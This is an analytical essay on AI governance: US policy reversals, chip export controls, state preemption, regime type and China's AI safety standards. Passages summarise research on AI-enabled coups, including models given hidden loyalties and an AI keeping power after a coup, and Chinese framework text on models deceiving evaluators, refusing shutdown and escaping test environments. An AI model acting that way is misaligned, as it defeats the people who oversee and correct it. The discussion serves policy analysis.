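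Trump later moved partway back toward government oversight of AI. In spring 2026 his administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, a "brief flirtation" according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. He planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June encourages developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A clause quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing.

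### Chip exports

Policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction twice since Trump returned to office. The table combines Becher's timeline in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* with later government announcements.

| Date | US government action | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | bars sales of the best AI chips to China | tighter |
| October 2023 | extends the controls to more chips | tighter |
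| January 2025 | issues the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system | tighter |
| April 2025 | halts sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to meet the earlier limits | tighter |
| May 2025 | stops enforcing the diffusion rule | looser |
| July–August 2025 | allows H20 sales again, then announces a 15% fee | looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | opens the way to sales of the stronger H200, for a 25% fee | looser |
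| November 2026 | restricts foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | tighter |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the AI diffusion rule five days before Biden left office. The rule covered advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. BIS announced its rescission in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), two days before companies had to comply, but did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months.

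In the meantime the rule was still law, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026). The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. That period runs past the next presidential election, so a new administration could in principle pursue sales that this one tolerated. According to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, BIS also had to explain that an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies in third countries still applied during the pause.

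The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Trump said that one side in the dispute behind the rule wanted to be friendly with China, that the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. Policy seems to have depended on which department was winning the argument.

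Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) nevertheless describes a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". This is a fair reading of the four years as a whole, but the loosening was substantial. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Not all of these approvals led to sales, but a later rule can't easily take back the chips that Chinese companies did receive.

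### State laws and federal preemption

States have also changed course without a change of party. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but omits the shutdown and audit requirements.

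In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis signed a broad AI law in 2024 that was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, and that May Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The state replaced the law before any court ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

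Those lawsuits were part of a wider contest over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the House's ten-year ban on state AI rules, Trump pursued preemption without Congress. In December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws this way.

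The proposals in Congress have become narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development in June 2026, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July, the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from adding duties in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules in these areas a minimum standard that would override only weaker state laws.

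Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that by the end of November she had not released the full text. State AI laws therefore remain in force unless a court blocks them. A federal floor would leave many of the differences between states that companies complain about. But those differences also protect against federal reversals, because a president can't cancel state laws such as SB 53 by revoking a federal order.

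### A two-state model

A simple model can separate how often rules are strong from how long they last. Suppose federal AI rules are either strong or weak for the whole of each four-year presidential term. At the end of a strong term, the government repeals the rules with probability p. At the end of a weak term, it strengthens them with probability q. In the long run the two kinds of change must balance, so if s is the share of terms with strong rules,

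sp = (1 − s)q, which gives s = q/(p + q)

A strong spell lasts 1/p terms on average, and a weak spell lasts 1/q. The middle column below uses illustrative values of p = 0.5 and q = 0.25, and the last column divides both by five.

| | p = 0.5, q = 0.25 | p = 0.1, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of terms with strong rules | 33% | 33% |
| Average strong spell | 8 years | 40 years |
| Average weak spell | 16 years | 80 years |
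| If rules are strong now, chance they stay strong for two more terms | 25% | 81% |
| If rules are weak now, chance of strong rules in at least one of the next two terms | 44% | 10% |

Both countries have strong rules a third of the time, but the second would be a much more reliable treaty partner. If China agreed to a limit on AI development that depended on American rules lasting through this term and the next two, it would have a one in four chance of getting what it was promised from the first country and about a four in five chance from the second.

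Frequent policy changes also discourage investment. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, then stopped shipping them and left them out of its sales forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A company that might lose a market this quickly has less reason to build for it. Similarly, a compliance testing laboratory that takes ten years to pay for itself makes little sense under rules that last eight years on average.

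The country with rare changes is safer if the rules are already strong. If they are weak and dangerous AI is likely within two terms, the country with frequent changes is safer because it is over four times as likely to strengthen them in time.

The model allows policy to change only between terms, but chip policy changed direction twice within one term. It also keeps p constant, though a rule may become harder to repeal once companies have paid to comply with it. Nobody can estimate p with much confidence from American experience, because the 2023 order provides the only example of a repeal at a change of president.

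### Whether China is steadier

China has no competitive elections to bring a rival party to power, and some of its AI rules have lasted. Since 2022, for example, companies have had to file certain algorithms with the government. But the State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and its 2025 plan no longer listed one, with little public explanation.

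China's policy on buying American chips is even harder to follow. According to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), Sacks said in January 2026 that China was "rejecting" the H200. Nvidia's third-quarter sales show that some Chinese customers were buying licensed chips by then. Beijing may have changed its mind, or it may never have refused completely. American reversals usually leave a published order, a lawsuit or a vote, so counting visible reversals will make China look steadier than it is. China's rules on content are probably steadier than American rules on AI developers, but a planner should give China a wide range for p instead of a low value.

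The difference also looks smaller from Beijing. Chinese experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the party-run newspaper Global Times, described the November tightening as something Washington had long wanted. If Chinese officials agree, they may dismiss any American loosening as temporary, which would make a negotiated limit harder to reach even when relations are good.

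### Whether AI policy is partisan

American voters are less divided on AI than on most issues. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. That summer, Pew Research Center found that about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI well, by 54% to 36%, but this may partly reflect who was president. In June 2026, CSIS judged that Trump's light-touch approach put him at odds with most of the country.

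Politicians in the same party also disagree. Newsom and Polis are both Democrats, and so is Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, who signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite an industry request for a veto. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, praised the November chip rule for closing loopholes the Trump administration had left. The 99 to 1 vote is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban on state rules, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, and many of the 99 senators would still support some form of preemption.

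Partisanship matters more for the choice of policy instrument. New presidents often cancel the orders of a predecessor from the other party, whatever voters think of the contents. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Trump can still veto their bills until January 2029. It is more useful for planners to ask whether a policy rests on a presidential order or on a law that both parties voted for than to assume that a Democratic victory means strong rules and a Republican one means weak rules.

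### Elections in scenario sets

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) dropped the 2024 American election from its parameters because it expected the new administration to matter mainly through things such as export controls, the release of downloadable models and the chance of a race with China. This was reasonable, because including both the election and its effects would have counted the same uncertainty twice, and the election result was known months before CFG finished its set.

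CFG's nine questions don't account for later elections. An agreement that 20 countries sign in 2027 and the United States abandons in 2029 would need a yes for 2027 and a no for 2029. Elections can also change several answers at once, so treating the questions as independent understates how often the answers change together. Planners could include elections without adding an axis by giving each scenario a date on which control of the government changes, and noting whether undoing the scenario's main rules would take a signature, a new regulation or an act of Congress.

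### When reversals help

Governments should be able to repeal early rules that are wrong. When BIS loosened the H200 controls in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to BIS. The administration had objected that the diffusion rule would downgrade dozens of countries to second-tier status and damage relations with them. Legislators may also be more willing to pass a rule if they know they can correct mistakes in it.

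This case depends on governments repealing bad rules more often than good ones. Suppose half of all early rules are mistakes. If the government repeals every rule with probability 0.5 per term, half of the rules that survive one term are still mistakes. If it instead repeals mistaken rules with probability 0.8 and good ones with probability 0.2, the overall repeal probability p is still 0.5, but only a fifth of the surviving rules are mistakes.

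Several American policies were reversed too early for experience to guide the changes. BIS abandoned the diffusion rule before companies had to comply, and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, so nobody learned how well either would have worked. The November 2026 chip rule had more evidence behind it. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and Chinese companies had used data centres abroad to train their models. After vetoing California's first bill, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and the second bill, SB 53, drew on their report.

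## Democracy, autocracy and regime stability

American AI policy changed direction several times between 2023 and 2026, but the system of government stayed the same. A scenario could also change the system itself. Regime type covers how leaders gain power and who can constrain or remove them.

### How regime type differs from capacity

V-Dem, a Swedish institute that collects expert ratings of political systems, sorts countries into four types. Closed autocracies don't hold multiparty elections to choose their rulers, and electoral autocracies hold them unfairly. Electoral democracies hold free and fair elections, and liberal democracies also have courts and legislatures that constrain the executive.

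A country's regime type is a poor guide to its capacity to regulate AI. China's internet regulator has a strong record of using its powers, yet *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places China among the world's least democratic countries. Britain is a democracy with excellent AI testers, but they can't order a company to do anything. Regime stability is a further variable. It is the likelihood that a country will keep the same regime type throughout the period a scenario covers.

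Most AI scenario sets hold regime type fixed. The Government Office for Science's scenarios have no axis for it, and none of the Centre for Future Generations' nine questions covers it. This is partly reasonable, because most regimes last longer than the period covered by a scenario that ends in 2030. A government office would also find it awkward to publish a scenario in which a close ally stops being a democracy. But if the United States is a democracy and China an autocracy in every scenario, a reader can't tell whether a difference between the two countries comes from their regimes or from something else, such as their supply of chips.

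Regime type could matter in AI scenarios because AI may help rulers stay in power or let a small group seize it, and because some regimes may keep international promises better than others.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can strengthen a ruler comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It combines 9,267 news-reported episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts and the software records of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. It compares prefectures, areas roughly the size of a large county, quarter by quarter.

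Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Using weather to isolate unrest unrelated to local politics gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38. But that estimate depends on how the software randomly splits the data. Across 100 different splits the median was 0.24, so the smaller figure is safer to quote.

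Showing that the technology worked is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that tends to bring people onto the streets when there is unrest elsewhere in China. In prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was over half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing rather than better-run local government. The one-quarter reduction is only borderline significant in the simplest version of the analysis, but it is more clearly significant after controlling for population.

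The contracts also helped the companies. Those that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, government spending on repression funded innovation, which in turn made repression more effective. Many economists have instead expected autocracies to fall behind in innovation because rulers may seize what inventors earn.

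Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. Their data end in 2020, before there were language models that could read millions of private messages. These models may well give a ruler much more control than cameras do, but nobody has measured their effect as carefully.

### Seizing power without human help

Insiders are a greater danger to most autocrats than street protest. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik studied 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two thirds of them. Rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials, and so does anyone trying to overthrow an elected government. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

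Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and hackers, a small group no longer needs thousands of people to obey it. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him or her and not to the law.
- Someone at an AI company gives a model a secret loyalty, which stays hidden while the army and civil service adopt the model and perhaps while it helps to build its successors.
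- A few people have sole access to models far better than anybody else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Their proposed remedies address these routes. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties and protect them from tampering. Governments would buy military AI only if it obeyed the law rather than one person. Several independent bodies would have access to the most capable models.

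One objection is that armies still consist of people, and replacing them with machines would take years and be hard to miss. This is a good objection to the first route, but a secret loyalty or a monopoly on hacking tools would need far fewer robots. Competition is more reassuring, because the leading American companies are so close in capability that nobody would have sole access for long unless the government merged their work into one project.

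A model trained to refuse illegal orders would have to decide who was right in a constitutional crisis, when both sides usually claim to be acting lawfully. Many people would be uneasy about an AI system that could overrule an elected president, though they might be equally uneasy about one that couldn't.

Readers have also debated how coups relate to the risk of AI itself taking control. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them at a time when few people could control it. A model with goals of its own could then keep the power, so a seemingly successful coup would not necessarily show that AI obeys someone. If so, precautions against human coups would also reduce the chance of an AI takeover.

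### Safeguards for a single AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could make such a project safer, without recommending that it pursue one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to block new training runs. Leaders and technical staff could each trigger an emergency pause. Staff could object anonymously through a representative, and internal auditors would check how managers handled risk. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959 for intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

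These precautions are sensible when a well-meaning government controls a dangerous model, but much weaker when the government wants to misuse it. Hastings-Woodhouse mostly treats AI-enabled power grabs as something foreign autocracies would attempt. A list of emergencies includes "internal power grabs", but the division that would prepare for them mainly tracks foreign adversaries. Warnings about dangerous capabilities would go to the board and to chosen officials in the executive branch, so a president planning to abuse the project could be among the first to learn what it could do.

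The safeguards also depend on institutions that a president can weaken. The dissent channel would rely on whistleblower protections, but in 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that handles federal whistleblowers' complaints. He also fired inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, from at least 17 agencies, according to Nord and colleagues. A board would be harder for a president to control if the president could not dismiss its members and the opposition chose some of them. Such a board would probably also be slower and leak more, which would be a drawback if a rival were close behind.

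### Whether democracies keep their promises

A country deciding whether to sign an AI agreement has to judge whether its rivals will honour it. Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that democracies can commit themselves more credibly because voters punish leaders who make a threat in public and then back down. He called this punishment an audience cost. Voters could likewise punish a president who broke a popular AI treaty.

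Tomz (2007) found some evidence for such costs in survey experiments, where Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then didn't than of one who had stayed out from the start. But Weeks, in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), found that autocracies in which a party or other elite can punish the leader signal resolve about as well as democracies do. Downes and Sechser (2012) corrected problems in the data on military threats and found no clear democratic advantage.

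Alliances resemble AI agreements more closely than threats do, but studies of them also conflict. Leeds (2003) found that democracies were less likely to violate their alliance commitments in wartime, whereas Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) found that they were less reliable allies. A free election can remove the leader who made a commitment, and the successor may not depend on the voters who wanted it.

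The case for a democratic advantage is stronger for secret cheating. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but gave the required six months' notice. Journalists, whistleblowers and financial disclosure make it hard for an American company to hide a large training run. Chinese officials, like anyone else, could read Anthropic's securities filing about its accelerating research.

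This openness would shrink if the government took over the work. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned its main details only after he became president. A treaty partner should therefore ask who would find out if a leader cheated and who could punish them, rather than rely on the country being called a democracy. Regime type would matter less under an agreement with good technical verification, such as inspections of data centres, if both governments let the inspectors in.

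### How V-Dem measures democratic decline

V-Dem's liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, civil liberties and constraints on the executive. Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies. They found that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

The size of the global decline in democracy depends on whether countries are weighted by population. The level of democracy in the average country is back to where it was in 1995, but the level experienced by the average person is back to where it was in 1978, because several of the most populous countries have declined. Neither average is very useful for AI scenarios, where the United States and China matter far more than even their populations would suggest.

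The United States' score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st in a single year. Nord and colleagues now class it as an electoral democracy, after more than 50 years as a liberal one. Of the score's components, legislative constraints fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61, while judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor.

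The score for elections didn't change, because V-Dem reassesses election quality only in election years and was still using its 2024 assessment. The November 2026 midterms are therefore an important test. In *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, McFaul (2026) argues that the Democratic victory ensures that any further attempts by Trump to undermine democratic institutions will fail. In *The 2026 US Midterms*, Kenworthy (2026) puts turnout at 49%, the highest in a midterm since the 1940s, but still sees threats to democracy. A Congress controlled by the opposition can at least hold hearings and withhold funding, so the score for legislative constraints may well recover in 2027.

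### Criticisms of the indices

V-Dem relies heavily on experts' judgement. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) used more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Experts may have become gloomier, or leaders may have found subtler ways to undermine democracy that these indicators miss. Little and Meng's reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, explained that they had wanted to provoke a debate, not settle how much democracy had changed.

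In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, tested for pessimism among experts. Those who had rated countries for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other participants. This is reassuring about V-Dem's choice of experts, but political scientists as a group could still be too pessimistic.

Other organisations agree on the direction of change in the United States but not on its size. The Century Foundation's *Century's New Democracy Meter Shows America Took an Authoritarian Turn in 2025* lowered the country's score from 79 to 57 out of 100 in a year. The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score* reports that Freedom House still classed the country as "free". Between July and October 2026, Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rated one area of American democracy as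 stable, five as under pressure and two as of serious concern.

The United States looks healthy by the kind of indicator Little and Meng use, since the president's party lost in both 2024 and 2026. But an AGI project could do most of its damage between elections, when oversight by Congress and the courts matters most. Only expert judgement measures that oversight at all well. Planners should therefore use V-Dem's scores for legislative and judicial constraints, with a wide margin of error, and give less weight to the overall index.

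### One AGI project under three regimes

Suppose in 2028 a capable government merges its country's leading AI companies into one secret project to build AGI, much like the US National Project in Barnett and Scher's scenarios. The scenario would be quite different under different regimes, even though it would score the same on an axis for governance strength.

| | Stable democracy | Eroding democracy | Autocracy |
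|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the project | legislature, courts and board | the same bodies on paper, but the leader can ignore or replace them | the ruler and a small circle |
| Who checks for secret loyalties | auditors who answer to several parties | auditors whom the leader can dismiss | security services loyal to the ruler |
| Who controls the AI after a change of leader | the election winner | perhaps nobody new, if the leader uses it to stay | whoever wins the struggle for succession |
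| What rivals can learn | budgets, hearings and some leaks | less, as staff fear punishment | little without spies or inspectors |

In a stable democracy, the project's biggest problems are probably technical. It has to keep its models from being stolen and make them do what their operators intend. Merging the companies might help, because one project is easier to protect and to pause than five competing ones.

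In an eroding democracy, the same merger removes the competition that made sole access unlikely, and it threatens the country's ability to recover. Poland and Brazil became more democratic again after the opposition won an election, and Nord and colleagues count ten countries recovering from an earlier decline. Each recovery depended on officials and soldiers accepting the result. A leader whose AI systems could replace those people might not have to leave office, so a decline that would have lasted eight years could become permanent.

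Outsiders can do little about domestic oversight in an autocracy. An AI project there might make the ruler safer from a coup, or it might give a rival in the security services a way to carry one out. Foreign governments would do best to work on verification and on contacts with the project's scientists.

The best first step is therefore probably security in the first case, independent control of the models in the second and verification in the third. This difference is a good reason to give regime type an axis in any scenario set that includes a government AGI project. A ministry planning chatbot rules for schools could safely leave regime type out of its scenarios.

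### Why "democracies win" needs testing

Some scenarios specify the winner's regime in advance, such as Pavel and colleagues' "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" and "Authoritarian Advantage". Their axes don't cover whether the United States is still a democracy at the end of "The New '90s", after its government has taken over AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it essential to stop autocracies from using AI to dominate the world, and Amodei gives a similar reason for not halting development.

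This is a serious argument, since a world dominated by an AI-equipped dictatorship might never recover. But it has two steps. The democracy has to get there first, and it has to remain a democracy while doing so. The chance of a democratic winner is the product of the two:

P(a democracy wins) = P(the US is first) × P(the US stays democratic, given that it is first)

Suppose a crash project raises the chance that the United States wins the AI race from 60% to 80%, but lowers the chance that it stays democratic from 90% to 65%. The chance of a democratic winner then falls slightly, from 54% to 52%. These numbers are invented and ignore other democracies, but under them the project is worthwhile only if American democracy still has at least a 67.5% chance of survival. Scenario writers could test this by following each winner for several years and asking whether its courts, legislature and voters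 could still remove the person in charge of the AI.

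## Strong governance aimed at the wrong thing

A democracy can pass strict AI rules in good time and enforce them, yet leave the worst dangers unaddressed because the rules target something else. Most scenario axes can't represent this because they run from weak governance to strong, with the strong end nearly always the safer one. Planners who treat the target of governance as a separate variable can describe futures in which stronger governance doesn't help or does harm.

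### Capacity multiplied by aim

Let capacity c run from 0 to 1 and aim a from −1 to 1. An aim of 1 means that enforcement reduces the harm a planner cares about as much as it could, 0 means that it makes no difference, and −1 means that it makes the harm as much worse as it could. Then

effect = c × a

Divided by the maximum of 4, the average capacity score is 0.6 for the EU and 0.4 for the United States. The table shows what happens when a government doubles its capacity from 0.4 to 0.8.

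| Aim | Effect at c = 0.4 | Effect at c = 0.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

Extra testers and inspectors help only if a is above zero. Changing the aim matters most in a capable state. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.4 where capacity is 0.8, but only 0.1 where it is 0.2.

Capacity can also outlast the government that built it. Suppose the next government has a 70% chance of having an aim of 0.5 and a 30% chance of having an aim of −0.5. The average aim is 0.2, so doubling capacity raises the expected effect from 0.08 to 0.16, but it also doubles the damage in the bad case. If the bad aim were −1, building capacity would be worthwhile only if the chance of the good aim were above two thirds.

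The model leaves out a good deal. Governments pursue several aims at once with different capacity for each, so a fuller version would sum c × a across all harms, weighted by importance. Capacity can improve aim, since officials who test AI models are more likely to notice that a rule covers the wrong ones. A rule that nobody enforces has no effect in the model, but cautious companies often obey such rules anyway. An aim of 0 also looks harmless in the model, even though the government has used up money and staff.

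### What Chinese regulators test for

China's internet regulator, the CAC, is capable but has focused mostly on speech. Companies preparing a chatbot for its approval follow a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion and promoting terrorism or pornography, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest include privacy, defamation, copyright and unreliable answers. None of the 31 is explicitly about AI escaping human control or helping people build weapons.

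The required tests have the same priorities. A company needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political risks, 100 for each of the nine forms of discrimination and no minimum for anything else. Its test questions must include at least 50 on each of those 17 risks, but only 20 on each of the others. The drafters of the national standard also dropped a passage from a 2024 forerunner with instructions for developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to create biological weapons, according to Bit Wise in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

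The standard does cover some safety matters. Companies must check their models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), monitor for malicious inputs, and keep training systems separate from those that serve the public. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a separate regulation that took effect in July 2026 and further protects children by banning virtual partners for minors.

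Chinese officials have written at length about more extreme dangers, but mostly in guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from a standards committee that the CAC guides, describes models that deceive evaluators, refuse to shut down and break out of test environments. A law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) calls the framework a non-mandatory yardstick for regulators. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that controlling politically sensitive content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and thought this unlikely to change.

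Aim should therefore depend on what regulators make companies do, not on which risks official documents mention. By that measure, China combines high capacity with an aim only slightly above zero for catastrophic risks. That could change quickly. The authorities already test models before release, according to Bit Wise, so they could add tests for hacking or weapons knowledge without creating a new agency, though they would need different experts. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China still has no comprehensive AI law, but in November officials promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

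### Emergency powers that speed AI up

Security powers are easy to redirect because the president usually decides what counts as a threat. President Biden used such powers to oversee AI developers. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025. In April he issued an order naming AI data centres as one cause of surging electricity demand and directing the Energy Department to make fuller use of its emergency authority over power stations. In May the department ordered a coal plant in Michigan to stay open, days before its planned closure.

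The department justified the Michigan order by citing the risk of power shortages that summer, so AI was only part of the reason. Still, a president can use strong powers to remove obstacles to AI development as well as to impose them. Someone who thinks the main danger is China reaching powerful AI first would see this aim as positive, while someone who thinks it is building such AI too quickly would see it as negative, and would worry more if the department were more effective.

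### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry or another interest group instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI regulation especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise that they know too little ask for expert help, and much of the expertise belongs to the companies. Ball points out that this can happen without anyone being corrupt.

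Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda, which is close to choosing what governance aims at. The interviews show what experts fear but don't measure how often capture occurs.

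The EU's AI Act is a partial case. In 2022, while lawmakers were considering whether to classify general-purpose models as high-risk, OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not by itself a high-risk system. The final law did not put general-purpose models in that category but created separate duties for them, and OpenAI's argument may have been right. China's 2025 standard is similarly hard to judge. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, and developers run the required tests themselves, but there is no public evidence that these companies asked for the passage on extreme risks to be removed.

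Capture can also produce rules too strict for all but the largest companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023) warns that licensing could burden developers with fewer resources, impede useful safety research and leave market power with a handful of companies. Groups other than AI companies can also capture regulation. Ball expects pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professions whose work AI threatens. A medical association, for example, could support a safety rule mainly to keep a cheaper competitor out of the clinic.

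### Audits that change little

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to reduce discrimination by hiring algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use these tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5.

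The employer must publish that 0.5, but the law doesn't require it to do anything about it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and cites a count of only 19 audits published in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports. The employers without reports may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them, so an outsider can't tell how many broke it. Fines start at only $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

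Some of the required measurements are also poor. For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can't reliably detect bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the top 20 scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

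Enforcement was also weak. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases. Better enforcement would produce more audit reports but probably wouldn't reduce discrimination much, because the law requires no remedy. The law may have had uncounted benefits, such as employers quietly dropping biased tools before an audit. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected candidate could use a published ratio in court.

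### Limits on training compute

A law can also have a sensible goal and enough enforcement but cover the wrong AI models. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is an example. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

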